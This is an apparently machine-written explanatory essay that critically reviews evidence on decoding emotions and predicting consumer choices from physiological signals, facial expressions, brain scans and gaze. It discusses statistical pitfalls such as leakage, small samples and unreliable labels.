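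The reviews also grouped the emotions differently. Dividing disgust into two kinds may reveal patterns that cancel out when a reviewer pools the two kinds. But if reviewers choose the subtypes after seeing the results, they can explain almost any inconsistency as a new subtype. Kreibig acknowledges that many of the patterns are tentative because they depend on few studies.

A reliable average difference between emotions may not help identify a particular episode. Siegel and colleagues point out that the average middle-class American family had 3.13 members in 2014, although no family did. Similarly, the average pattern for anger could differ from the average for fear without appearing in any one angry person. They add that two research teams using the same films and music each found patterns that distinguished emotions in their own data, but the two teams' patterns did not match. More recently,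 *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* reported bodily states that occurred more often during some emotional film clips than others. The participants were all healthy older adults, and they all saw the clips in the same order, so fatigue could have contributed to the differences.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of the 2018 review's two senior authors, is the main proponent of the population view. Defenders of the fingerprint hypothesis interpret the results differently. One of them, Robert Levenson, argues that laboratory methods are often too weak to produce the full emotion and its pattern. He may be right, but this makes the hypothesis hard to test, and it doesn't help marketers, because a chocolate advertisement is usually an even weaker stimulus.

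In Kreibig's review, the state closest to wanting is "anticipatory pleasure", which covers appetite and sexual arousal. In most of the studies, people's hearts slowed when they looked at pictures or films of something desirable and sped up when they imagined it. The same want could therefore slow or quicken the pulse, depending on whether the person is viewing its object or imagining it. Heart rate also rose in anger, fear, happiness and joy, so a faster pulse alone gives little indication of whether someone likes what they see, although *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* classes heart rate among the measures that track valence.

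### Wearable devices and unfamiliar people

Developers of wearable devices hope that machine learning will find patterns that simpler statistics miss. *Wearable-Based Emotion Recognition Using Electrocardiogram and Galvanic Skin Response and Instrumentation Audit* (Bulbul, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 that used heart signals, skin conductance or both. Several of the studies used DREAMER, a public dataset of 23 people watching 18 film clips. The review lists accuracies from 68% to 98% for classifying arousal on this dataset. Bulbul and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because researchers sorted the ratings into different numbers of classes and split the data for training and testing differently.

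The second problem can make a decoder look much better than it is. Suppose developers cut a two-minute recording into twelve pieces and randomly split them between training and testing. Neighbouring pieces from the same person are very similar, so the decoder can do well by recognising the person and the clip, even if it has learned nothing general about arousal. A stricter test keeps all of a person's data out of training. Bulbul and colleagues found that only a limited number of studies did this. None used a completely independent dataset, such as one recorded with a different device, so it is unclear how well any of the decoders would work elsewhere.

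The datasets are also small. Besides DREAMER, the most widely used ones have 15 to 58 participants. Their documentation often omits basic facts about the measurements, such as how well the electrodes made contact with the skin, so it is hard to know whether a better result comes from the model or the sensor. *Emotion Recognition from Peripheral Physiological Signals* (2026), a review of 448 studies, describes a gradual move towards realistic conditions but concludes that the field still needs new datasets, especially ones that label people's feelings continuously.

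Training a decoder on the person it will be used on avoids the problem of differences between people, but the decoder might still become unreliable within days. Picard and colleagues reported in 2001 that they could distinguish eight emotions with 81% accuracy in a single person recorded over several weeks. They also found that different emotions on the same day tended to produce more similar signals than the same emotion on different days.

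In daily life, climbing stairs, drinking coffee and talking can also change a person's heartbeat and breathing. Hovsepian, al'Absi and colleagues (2015), in *cStress*, built a stress detector from these two signals and tested it on new people in the laboratory and in daily life. In the laboratory, it detected 89% of stressful periods and gave false alarms in 5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 18. During a week of ordinary life, its results matched people's own reports of stress 72% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, and some of the gap may come from the reports, since nobody controlled when people were stressed. But advertising only the laboratory figure would give a misleading idea of how the device performs.

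### The quality of the labels

A decoder also depends on the labels it learns from. Some datasets use participants' ratings of their own feelings, some use observers' judgements, and others use the emotion that a film was supposed to produce. In the last case, a person who finds a frightening film funny is labelled as frightened. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* notes that researchers usually start with a list of emotions and choose the films or music that best separate them. This makes the categories look more distinct than they may be in ordinary life.

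Observers can disagree too. Fron (2024), in *Nuances of Interrater Agreement on Automatic Affect Prediction from Physiological Signals*, a bachelor's thesis covering 27 datasets, found that the number of people rating each recording varied widely. Random errors in the labels put a ceiling on how accurate a decoder can appear:

highest possible correlation with the labels = √(reliability of the labels)

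Reliability here is the correlation between two independent sets of labels for the same moments. If it is .64, even a decoder that tracked the true feeling perfectly would correlate at only .80 with either set. More reliable labels would raise this limit, but researchers can't get them just by asking people more often. *Emotion Recognition from Peripheral Physiological Signals* warns that reporting feelings continuously while watching a demanding film may overwhelm people.

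### Twelve teams and one dataset

Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025) avoided many of these comparison problems in *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts* by giving 12 research teams the same data and tests. The data came from 30 people in Germany who watched eight videos, two each for amusement, fear, boredom and relaxation. While watching, they moved a joystick on a grid to rate how pleasant and how energetic they felt, each on a nine-point scale. Sensors recorded their hearts, sweat, breathing, skin temperature, and facial and shoulder muscles. The teams had to predict the joystick ratings from the sensor data.

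All the teams did better than random guesses in every test. In 46% of tests, they also beat a tougher benchmark, a rule that ignored the sensors and always predicted the average rating in the training data.

| What was new in the test | What the decoder had already seen | Teams that beat the average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Other people watching the same videos | 7 of 12 |
| The later part of each video | The same people watching the earlier part | 7 of 12 |
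| The emotion | The same people in the other three emotional states | 5 of 12 |
| The video | The same people watching another video meant to produce the same emotion | 3 of 12 |

The result in the last row is the most discouraging for anyone who wants to predict reactions to a new advertisement. Only three teams did better than guessing the same value every time, even though the decoders had been trained on data from the same people in what was supposed to be the same emotional state.

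The organisers then took three of the most promising decoders and replaced the sensor data with random noise. Accuracy fell in all but one of the tests, so the decoders had learned something from the bodily signals. But the real signals reduced the error by at most 0.33 points compared with noise. Most of the decoders' accuracy came from the ratings people typically gave.

The teams' results conflict on whether familiar people are easier to predict. One team's decoder made smaller errors on new people than on later data from people it had already seen, while other teams' decoders made larger errors on new people. A researcher who saw only one of these decoders might have concluded that the relation between body and feeling is much the same in everyone, or that it is highly individual, depending on the decoder.

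The two tests differ in more than familiarity, which may help to explain the conflict. Decoders tested on new people had been trained on other people's reactions to every part of the same videos. Decoders tested on familiar people were given scenes for which their training data contained no reactions from anyone. The first test would therefore favor decoders that learn how people typically react at each point in a video, while the second would favor those that learn a person's habits. Researchers would have to use the same scenes in both tests to isolate the effect of familiarity. Coles and colleagues could not find another dataset with similar measurements in which to check their results.

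### What a face shows

To read a face, an observer or a program first identifies the muscle movements and then infers a feeling from them. The first step is easier. Many programs use the Facial Action Coding System, which divides expressions into 46 units, such as raising the inner brow or pulling up the corners of the lips. According to *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (2026), one version of FaceReader, a widely used commercial program, correctly labelled 88% of the clear, posed expressions in two standard collections. Such programs do worse on spontaneous expressions, which are usually weaker, and often classify them as neutral. In one experiment, electrodes on the facial muscles of people passively watching faces detected changes, but FaceReader detected none.

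The second step is more controversial. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed about a thousand papers on whether facial movements reveal emotions. Its five authors, from psychology, neuroscience and computer science, began with different views. They concluded that people smile when happy, frown when sad and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But by Barrett's summary, people scowl in fewer than 30% of episodes of anger. The rest of the time they may cry, smile or keep their faces still.

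The review found much less evidence on how often people scowl without being angry, although they do scowl when concentrating or confused. Without that figure, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a scowl. The absence of a scowl, however, is weak evidence that someone isn't angry. Even if people never scowled unless they were angry, it would lower a 10% probability of anger only to about 7%.

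A later meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) estimated a correlation of .30 between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly they showed its predicted expression. Reported intensity therefore accounted for about 9% of the variation in the intensity of expressions.

Defenders of *basic emotion theory*, which holds that several emotions evolved with characteristic expressions, reply that people often hide or exaggerate their feelings depending on who they are with, so a missing scowl doesn't show that anger lacks an expression. This may save the theory, but it also means that a camera can misread a shopper who hides a feeling. Defenders also reply that critics concentrate on a few stereotyped faces. In *Mapping the Passions*, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) argue that people express many more than six emotions, and that they use the voice, gaze, posture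 and head as well as the facial muscles. If so, sorting still faces into six categories is a poor way to test the theory or to read people.

Basic emotion theorists have also studied facial expressions outside the laboratory. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and these associations were about 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that facial expressions aren't arbitrary local habits. But the study measured the context and not what people felt, so smiles may be common at weddings everywhere without showing whether a particular guest is happy.

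Much of the older evidence for universal facial expressions came from recognition studies, in which people in many countries matched posed faces to the same emotion words. This agreement depends partly on giving people the words. When Gendron and colleagues (2014) asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces without supplying emotion words, the Himba participants didn't sort the faces into the same categories as Americans did.

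The voice has similar limitations. People generally speak louder and at a higher pitch when aroused, but delight and rage can both have that effect, so valence is harder to hear than arousal. Many of the recordings used to train speech decoders come from actors, who may express emotions more clearly than other people. Bulbul and colleagues say that methods based on the voice or the face are often inaccurate and that culture, gender and age affect their results.

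### Predicting which sweet people will take

Marketers may only need to know which of two products a person will choose, and a smile could help predict that even if it doesn't always mean happiness. In 1995, Derbaix found that hand-coded facial expressions added nothing to viewers' own accounts when predicting their attitudes to advertisements and brands. Later studies with automated coding found that smiling was related to how much people liked an advertisement, particularly if it was funny. But these studies mostly used attitudes as the outcome, so they provide little evidence about whether facial expressions can reveal more than asking does.

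In *Face reading technology*, Karapanagiotis, Krause and Krick (2026) showed 103 people advertisements for six confectionery products, either as videos of 15 to 20 seconds or as posters for three seconds each, while FaceReader analysed their faces. The participants then rated their emotions, the advertisements and the products, including whether each product tasted good and whether they would buy it. Finally, they chose between every pair of products and picked one to take away. The researchers analysed the 95 participants with complete data.

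The simplest model used people's ratings of the advertisements and products to predict their choices between pairs, and it classified 79% of the choices correctly. Accuracy stayed at 79% when either reported emotions or facial data were added. These figures are probably somewhat too high because the models were tested on the same choices used to fit them, but they provide no evidence that facial data improves accuracy once people have rated the products.

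The researchers also trained neural networks and tested them on participants left out of the training. Every network used the product and advertisement ratings, plus either reported emotions or facial data.

| Choice and group | Guess from average choices | With reported emotions | With facial data | *p*-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two, everyone | 50.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% | .42 |
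| One of two, video | 50.5% | 73.9% | 74.3% | .53 |
| One of two, poster | 50.9% | 71.3% | 71.7% | .56 |
| One of six, everyone | 20.9% | 27.7% | 30.2% | .10 |
| One of six, video | 19.2% | 19.3% | 23.0% | .03 |
| One of six, poster | 23.6% | 25.8% | 23.3% | .17 |

For choices between pairs, the facial data made almost no difference. The only significant result was for people who had watched videos and were choosing one of six products to take away, and there are two reasons to be cautious about it. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none, and with six comparisons, at least one *p*-value is fairly likely to fall below .05 by chance. This *p*-value is also probably too low, because it was calculated from 100 random divisions of the same 48 people as if they were separate tests.

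The network with reported emotions was also a weak baseline. It did no better than guessing from average choices, even though its inputs included how much each person liked each product, probably because it was trained on only about 23 people. A simple rule predicting that people will take the product they rated highest would be a fairer comparison. The network with facial data, unlike the other, could also track changes over time, so some of the difference in results may come from its design.

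For viewers of the videos, the paper also reports much higher accuracy from one method, 96% with facial data and 81% with reported emotions. These figures are bound to be exaggerated, because the researchers repeated the analysis on 15 divisions of the data and reported the best result. Karapanagiotis and colleagues conclude that facial data significantly improve predictions of both kinds of choice, but their tests on new people support this only weakly for choices among six and don't support it for choices between pairs.

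They suggest that faces may reveal reactions people are unaware of, and that people may forget what they felt by the time they are asked. The second explanation seems plausible, because participants rated their emotions only after seeing all six advertisements. If it is right, asking people after each advertisement might work as well as filming their faces.

### Frowns and donations

*Facial obstructions and baseline correction* describes a study in which 88 people looked at 32 pictures of dogs, some of them ill or injured. After each picture, they could give up to 10 units of a 320-unit payment, worth about $12 in all, to an animal charity. FaceReader analysed everyone's face, and 43 participants also had electrodes over the muscles that produce smiles and frowns. Later, everyone saw the pictures again and rated their feelings.

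The researchers averaged the results for each picture and correlated the averages. In the group without electrodes, donations correlated at −.96 with reported pleasantness and at −.83 with FaceReader's measure of valence. In the group with electrodes, these correlations were −.77 and −.51, and donations correlated at .86 with activity in the frowning muscle. By all three measures, people gave more to the dogs that made them feel worse. Activity in the smiling muscle was unrelated to donations, perhaps because few of the pictures were cheerful. FaceReader's measure of arousal was not related to donations or to how aroused people said they felt.

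FaceReader probably did worse in the second group because the electrodes and tape covered 10 to 12 square centimetres of the face, including part of the brow. The program's accuracy also depended on subtracting each person's expression in the second before the picture appeared. Without that step, its correlation with donations in the group without electrodes weakened from −.83 to −.65. Beards, glasses and a habitually stern expression could cause similar problems outside a laboratory.

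These correlations are far higher than any in the confectionery study, mainly because they compare pictures using averages over more than 40 people, which removes most of the differences between individuals. A charity could use such averages to choose a picture for a campaign, but they don't show that people who frown more also give more. The researchers also didn't test whether adding facial expression to people's ratings improved the prediction of donations. In the group without electrodes, the ratings alone predicted average donations so well that there was little room for improvement. The ratings had an advantage, though, because participants gave them after deciding how much to donate, and that decision may have influenced the feelings they reported.

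A pleasant expression can be a misleading sign of preference. Participants' faces were least happy when they looked at the dogs they most wanted to help, so a charity that chose the pictures that made people smile most would have picked the ones that raised the least money.

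## How well do brain activity and gaze predict one person's choices?

Facial expressions add little to people's own ratings in predicting their choices. Brain activity might do better, because activity in some regions rises with how much a person values something, not just with how aroused they are. In practice, researchers who use brain scans to predict which of two options someone will choose are usually right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gaze also predicts choices, but partly because looking at something makes a person more likely to choose it.

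### Signals of value in the brain

Neuroscientists use *subjective value* to mean how much an option is worth to a particular person at a particular moment. They estimate it from behaviour, such as the most someone will pay for a snack, and look for brain activity that rises and falls with it. They find this activity most consistently in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Webb and colleagues cite meta-analyses of more than 200 datasets in which activity in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex followed the values people placed on consumer goods, gambles, charitable donations and political options. Because the same regions respond to such different things, many researchers think the brain converts options into a *common currency*, which would allow someone to compare a sandwich with a theatre ticket.

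These regions also seem to respond to value when people aren't asked to assess it. In an experiment by Lebreton and colleagues (2009), people judged the age of faces, houses and paintings, and activity in both regions still correlated with how much they liked each one.

Most of this research starts with a known value and measures the activity that goes with it. To predict a choice, researchers have to reason in the other direction, usually in four steps:

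1. They show the person each option and record the response in one or more brain regions, allowing a few seconds for the blood flow to change.
2. For each pair of options, they subtract the response to B from the response to A. Call the difference *D*.
3. They use some of the person's choices to fit a formula that turns *D* into a probability, commonly the logistic formula below.
4. They use the fitted formula to predict choices that played no part in the fitting.

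P(person chooses A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*D*))

The fitting procedure finds the values of *b*₀ and *b*₁ that make the observed choices most probable. If *b*₀ is 0 and *b*₁ is 2, a difference of 0.2 gives a probability of about 60% that the person chooses A, and a difference of 1 gives about 88%. If *b*₁ is 0, the brain response does not help predict the choice. If the model includes several brain regions, each has its own coefficient.

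### Shopping in a scanner

In an influential early study, *Neural Predictors of Purchases* (2007), Knutson, Rick and colleagues scanned 26 people aged 18 to 26 while they shopped. Participants had $20 to spend in each of two sessions and saw a total of 80 products, offered at a quarter of the retail price. They saw each product, then its price, and then chose "yes" or "no", with four seconds for each step. The two words swapped sides at random so that nobody could plan which button to press in advance. After each session, the researchers drew one trial at random and carried out the participant's decision. On average, people chose to buy about 30% of the products.

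The researchers concentrated on three regions:

- The nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active when people saw products they wanted, and this activity predicted purchases before the price appeared.
- The medial prefrontal cortex was more active when the price was low compared with what the person was willing to pay.
- The right insula was less active after the price appeared if the person went on to buy the product.

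In another experiment, with eight men, Knutson and colleagues delayed the price by four seconds, and the prefrontal and insula responses came later too. This is good evidence that those two regions were responding to the price and not belatedly to the product. They suggest that accumbens activity reflects an anticipated gain and insula activity an anticipated loss, so that people weigh the pleasure of getting something against the pain of paying. But insula activity did not correlate significantly with how excessive the price was, so the evidence for the "pain of paying" is weaker than the evidence that the accumbens responds to attractive products.

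After the scan, participants rated how much they wanted each product and how much they would pay for it. The researchers then fitted three models to 3,909 decisions and compared the models using pseudo-R², which measures how much better a model fits than one that gives every decision the same probability. Pseudo-R² is 0 if the model fits no better and 1 if it fits perfectly.

| Information in the model | Pseudo-R² |
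|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.528 |
| Activity in the three brain regions | 0.105 |
| Both | 0.533 |

Adding the brain data to the self-reports therefore improved the fit by 0.005. This improvement was statistically significant, but with thousands of decisions, even a very small improvement can be. The significance test also probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the decisions weren't independent. People saw each product twice and usually made the same decision both times. Even the 0.105 is probably not all due to brain activity, because every model also allowed for some participants being more likely to buy than others.

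In one respect, the comparison favored the ratings over the brain scans. Participants gave their ratings after deciding what to buy, so they may have adjusted them to fit their choices. Subtracting the price from what someone says they would pay also comes close to asking whether they bought the product. Ratings collected before the scan might have predicted choices less well, and the brain data might then have improved the predictions more.

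Knutson and colleagues also tested the brain data on decisions left out of the fitting. They used equal numbers of purchases and refusals, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions from the brain data were right 60% of the time. They left self-reports out of this test because people had given them after the decisions, so the study doesn't show whether scans improve on self-reports when predicting new choices. The researchers suggest that scans may be most useful when people's reports and behaviour diverge, though the two agreed closely in this study.

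### Predicting choices from people who aren't choosing

The participants in the shopping study knew they were about to make a decision, and their brains may already have been making it. A more demanding test is to predict choices from responses recorded when people have nothing to choose.

Ifat Levy and colleagues (2011), in *Choice from Non-Choice*, first located each person's value regions with a separate task in which they accepted or refused gambles. Twelve people then viewed each of 20 goods, including DVDs, CDs, stationery and lottery tickets, 11 times while a scanner recorded their brain responses. Outside the scanner, they chose between every pair of goods twice. The researchers predicted that people would choose the good that had produced the stronger response, and they were right about 56% of the time. They were right 83% of the time for the two goods furthest apart in the ranking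 of brain responses, but that figure comes from only 12 pairs, one per person.

People changed their choice on 9.3% of the pairs when they saw them again. Even the best rule that always predicted the same choice for a pair would therefore have been right only about 95% of the time, which is still far above 56%.

Webb and colleagues reanalysed these data with a better statistical model and raised the accuracy of predictions from brain responses to between 58% and 60%. A model using only each good's price and average Amazon star rating was right about 65% of the time, and a model combining price, rating and brain responses was right 70% or 71% of the time. The researchers calculated these figures on the same choices they used to fit the models, but they report similar results when they kept half of the data for testing.

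Prices and Amazon ratings, which reflect other people's opinions, predicted a participant's choices better than the participant's own brain scans did. Adding the scans to the prices and ratings improved the predictions, presumably because the scans contained information about how the participant differed from other people. But the participant could have provided that information by rating the goods, and Webb and colleagues did not compare the scans with participants' own ratings.

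Smith and colleagues object that Levy's participants weren't viewing the goods passively, because every few trials they had to decide whether to buy one. In their own experiment with snacks, the choices came as a surprise. They scanned 35 people, 27 of whom kept still enough to provide usable data, and used 17 of those 27 for the predictions about individuals. Each person made 50 choices, and no snack appeared in more than one pair. The researchers left out two choices at a time, fitted a model to the other 48 and used it to predict the two.

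The brain images had about 45,000 locations but there were only 48 choices, so some combination of locations would fit the choices perfectly by chance. To limit this, the researchers used LASSO, a method that penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to zero, so a location stays in the model only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The predictions were right 61.3% of the time. Accuracy fell when the researchers used only the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Other regions may help because attention and arousal also vary with value, in which case the decoder isn't using value signals alone.

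Smith and colleagues conclude that their method works for nine of the 17 people, with an average accuracy of 68%, but not for the other eight, with an average of about 54%. However, results based on 50 choices each would differ by chance even if the true accuracy were 61.3% for everyone. The lowest result would then typically be about 49% and the highest about 74%. The actual range was only slightly wider, from 44% to 76%. The researchers found no relation between a person's result and their attentiveness, head movement or strength of preference. There is some evidence of a real difference between the groups, since higher predicted probabilities went with more correct predictions only among the nine. But the researchers used the same choices to divide people into the groups, so only a second session could show whether the same people are predictable again.

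| Study | People analysed | What they were doing in the scanner | Accuracy from scans (guessing: 50%) | Simpler comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knutson and colleagues | 26 | Deciding whether to buy | 60% | Self-reports fitted the decisions much better |
| Levy and colleagues | 12 | Viewing goods, with occasional decisions | 56% | Price and strangers' ratings: about 65% |
| Smith and colleagues | 17 | Viewing snacks, with no choice expected | 61.3% | Own ratings, given after choosing: 85% to 90% |

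The last row shows how little a scan should change our prediction. Suppose someone rates crisps above nuts, and people choose the snack they rate higher 85% of the time. The likelihood ratio for crisps is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. A scan that is right 60% of the time then favours nuts, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If the errors are independent and the options were equally likely to begin with, the odds on crisps fall from 5.7 to about 3.8, and the probability falls from 85% to 79%, so crisps are still the best prediction. Ratings given before the choice would probably be less accurate than 85%, but the scan could reverse the prediction only if the ratings were less accurate than the scan.

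### How much is noise?

A decoder can do badly because brain activity has little to do with the choice or because the scanner measures the activity badly. Webb and colleagues try to separate the two possibilities. Their model treats the measured response as

response = *a* + γ × value + measurement error

where *a* and γ are constants. The error has several causes. The person may value an item differently in the scanner and at the moment of choice, the researchers may have picked slightly the wrong part of the brain, and the scanner itself is imprecise. When researchers use these noisy responses to predict choices, the error pulls the estimated coefficient *b*₁ towards zero.

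A simple calculation gives an idea of how much noise can matter. Suppose a person always takes the option they value more, and that both true differences in value and measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Then

expected accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

where ρ is the correlation between the measured and true differences in value. If half of the variation in the measured differences comes from real differences in value, ρ is √0.5 and the predictions will be right 75% of the time. If only a tenth does, they will be right about 60% of the time. So an accuracy of 60% is compatible with a perfect relation between value and choice, measured very badly. It is also compatible with an accurate measurement of something only loosely related to value.

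Because Levy's participants chose between each pair of items twice, Webb and colleagues could estimate how much of the unexplained variation came from measurement error. A real fluctuation in how much someone values an item should make their two choices differ, but an error in the scan stays the same for both. Webb and colleagues attributed more than 95% of this variation to measurement error, which they call an upper limit because their method tends to overestimate the error.

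In the experiment, for example, people chose lottery tickets with bigger prizes over the $10 ticket. Without a correction for measurement error, the model predicted that demand would rise by only 2% for the larger prizes when it used activity in the prefrontal cortex, and by 5% when it used activity in the striatum. With the correction, the figures were roughly 10% and 20%, still far too low for such an easy choice.

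Repeating the measurement can help. If a tenth of the variation is real and the errors are independent, averaging four times as many responses would raise the expected accuracy from 60% to about 69%. But repetition won't remove errors that recur each time, such as when a bright red package produces a strong response for reasons unrelated to its value. People also get bored, and their responses may fade.

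Even with a perfect scanner, researchers would have to explain why a person chooses differently on different occasions. Webb and colleagues distinguish two causes. The value someone places on an item may fluctuate, so that they choose what they want most at each moment, or they may make a mistake in comparing the options or carrying out the choice. A signal that separated these causes could show that a person had chosen something they didn't prefer at the time. Webb and colleagues couldn't separate them with their data, but they cite research on perception suggesting that less than 10% of the randomness in people's choices arises after the brain has evaluated the options. The share may be different for purchases.

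Another test of the scanner is to scan the same people twice. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) reports the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the proportion of the variation between people that stays the same from one scan to the next. A value of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same scores, and researchers who want to compare individuals usually hope for at least .6. Across 90 experiments with 1,008 participants, the average was .397. In two further datasets, in which 45 and 20 people repeated a set of common tasks, the averages for regions of interest ranged from .067 to .485.

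These results most weaken claims about differences between people, such as that one customer's brain is more sensitive to rewards than another's. Just as unreliable labels limit how well a decoder can match them, a reliability of .397 limits a brain measure's correlation with any stable trait to about .63. Predicting whether someone will choose crisps or nuts depends instead on how one brain responds to two items, so a region's responses could rank the items consistently in everyone even if they were useless for ranking people.

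In a reply, Kragel and colleagues (2021) argued that Elliott and colleagues had examined the wrong kind of measure. The average activity of a single region can be unreliable, but decoders that combine activity from many parts of the brain are often much more reliable, especially over short intervals. This is a good reason not to dismiss fMRI in general, but it doesn't show that decoders of preference are reliable. To test that, researchers would have to scan people again and see whether the same decoder still predicted their choices.

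### Accuracy that is too good to be true

Smith and colleagues' decoder was at first much more accurate, predicting well over 80% of choices correctly. Their first ten participants had each chosen one snack from each of 200 pairs, so the same snacks appeared in many pairs. The researchers were suspicious of the high accuracy and found the reason for it.

Suppose a person chooses crisps over nuts and nuts over raisins, and the decoder is trained on both choices. Those choices alone are enough to predict that the person will choose crisps over raisins. The decoder can make the same prediction because, among 45,000 locations, there will probably be one that happened to be active only when the person saw crisps, and another that was active only for raisins. LASSO keeps these locations and gives them coefficients that match the snacks' places in the person's ranking. The decoder can then predict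 the choice by identifying the snacks, even if the activity has nothing to do with value. Statisticians call this *leakage*, because information from the training data has reached the test. The later participants saw each snack in only one pair, which prevented this leakage, and accuracy was 61.3%.

Leakage can be more subtle. Knutson and colleagues chose their three brain regions in advance, but they used all of the participants' data to fix the regions' exact positions. They also included the right insula and not the left because only the right one distinguished purchases from refusals in the same data once the price appeared. The decisions they later held back for testing had therefore already influenced the model. The effect is probably small because the model had only three brain measures, but the 60% figure may be slightly too high.

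Small samples exaggerate accuracy in another way. A decoder that guesses at random between two options will be right 50% of the time on average, but in a test of 50 choices it could easily score anywhere from 36% to 64%. If 20 teams each test such a decoder, the best result will typically be about 63%. If a journal publishes only that result, readers will think the method works. The same thing can happen within a study if researchers try many brain regions and report the most successful. *Appearance Matters* (Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues, 2012) reported an accuracy of "up to 61.2%", the figure for the best regions, in predicting which of two food packages people would choose. One of these regions processes visual information, so the decoder may have detected how the packages looked rather than how much people valued them.

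### Experiences, money and brainwaves

More recent work suggests that the best brain region for predicting a choice depends on what the person is choosing. Basavaraj, Reimann and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal blood oxygenation predicts choices about everyday consumer experiences*, used deep learning to study risky choices. Activity in the ventral striatum and insula was important for predicting choices about money, as in earlier studies, while activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, was key to predicting choices about experiences.

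Basavaraj and colleagues suggest that people decide about experiences by recalling similar ones from their own lives. This is plausible and would explain why people take different risks with experiences and with money. But it relies on reverse inference from activity in the hippocampus, which also helps people navigate and imagine the future. The result doesn't refute the idea of a common currency, since the brain could use memories to work out a value and then represent it in the usual regions. It does suggest that a decoder trained on gambles may not reliably predict which holiday someone wants.

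EEG is much cheaper than fMRI, and marketers can use it outside a hospital or university. Telpaz, Webb and Levy (2015), in *Using EEG to Predict Consumers' Future Choices*, used much the same design as the earlier scanning experiment. People looked at products one at a time, without choosing, and later chose between pairs of them. When people saw products they preferred, an electrode over the middle of the forehead region recorded a larger N200, a dip in voltage about 200 milliseconds after a picture appears, and weaker slow waves in the theta band. These measures predicted later choices, and did so better when the responses to the two products differed more.

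The brain's electrical response to a single picture is small compared with its other electrical activity, so researchers usually average over many presentations. They can get a clearer result by comparing the average response to all the products someone likes with the average for all those they dislike, but a marketer wants to know about one product. Goto, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Can Brain Waves Really Tell If a Product Will Be Purchased?*, therefore tried to infer preferences from the responses to single products.

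EEG is also vulnerable to leakage, because the signal drifts as people tire and the electrodes dry out. In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li and colleagues (2021) re-examined a claim that a decoder could tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at about 83% of the time. The original experiment showed all the pictures of one kind together, so the decoder could succeed by detecting when in the session the signal was recorded. When Li and colleagues showed the pictures in random order, accuracy fell to around chance. An experiment on preference would have the same problem if it showed all the expensive products first.

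### Looking and choosing

Gaze is easier to record than brain activity, and people generally look longer at the option they go on to choose. They may be looking at what they already prefer, or looking at an option may help lead them to choose it. The *attentional drift-diffusion model* describes how looking could influence choice.

In an ordinary drift-diffusion model, a person deciding between two options gathers evidence about them, moment by moment, and the balance of evidence, *V*, drifts up or down with some random noise. They choose the left option if *V* reaches +1 and the right option if it reaches −1. In the attentional version, the person gives less weight to the option they aren't looking at:

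while looking left: change in *V* = *d* × (*L* − θ*R*) + noise

while looking right: change in *V* = *d* × (θ*L* − *R*) + noise

*L* and *R* are the values of the two options, *d* is the speed at which evidence accumulates, and θ (between 0 and 1) is the weight of the option the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference. *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) fitted the model to 39 people choosing between snacks. The best fit had a θ of about 0.3 and a *d* of about 0.2 per second.

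Suppose someone values chocolate at 4 and an orange at 5. While they look at the chocolate, the evidence moves towards it at 0.2 × (4 − 0.3 × 5) = 0.5 per second. While they look at the orange, the evidence moves towards the orange at 0.2 × (5 − 0.3 × 4) = 0.76 per second. If they divide their time equally, the average drift is 0.13 per second towards the orange, which they value more. But if they look at the chocolate 70% of the time, the average drift is about 0.12 per second towards the chocolate. With the noise that Krajbich and colleagues estimated, the probability of choosing the chocolate would rise from roughly a third to roughly two thirds, although the person's values hadn't changed.

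The model's good fit to the data doesn't establish that gaze affects choice, since people may look longer at an option because they already lean towards it. Experiments that control where people look provide better evidence. Shimojo and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, displayed two faces alternately on opposite sides of a screen, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300. After several repetitions, people preferred the face they had looked at longer about 59% of the time. When the faces appeared in the same place, so people didn't have to move their eyes, the effect disappeared. Armel, Beaumel and Rangel (2008) found a similar effect with appetising snacks, but when the foods were unpleasant, people were less likely to choose the one they had looked at longer. The model also predicts this reversal, because looking at an unpleasant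 food gives its unpleasantness more weight.

The effect of gaze on choice in these experiments is modest, and preferences may also influence gaze. But the effect makes it harder to infer preferences from gaze. If a shop puts one brand under a spotlight, customers will look at it longer, and some will buy it because of that. An eye-tracker would then predict the purchases correctly, but it would partly be measuring the effect of the spotlight. A researcher would need to vary which brand was lit, or ask customers before they came in, to find out what they wanted beforehand. People may also look at something for a long time because a package is confusing or a food is disgusting.

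The same gaze pattern appears when people judge AI-generated images. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) recorded people's eye movements while they chose the better of two images, a task that developers use to collect preferences for training AI systems. About one second before people responded, their gaze shifted towards the image they would choose. This signal has limited practical use when the person is about to answer anyway.

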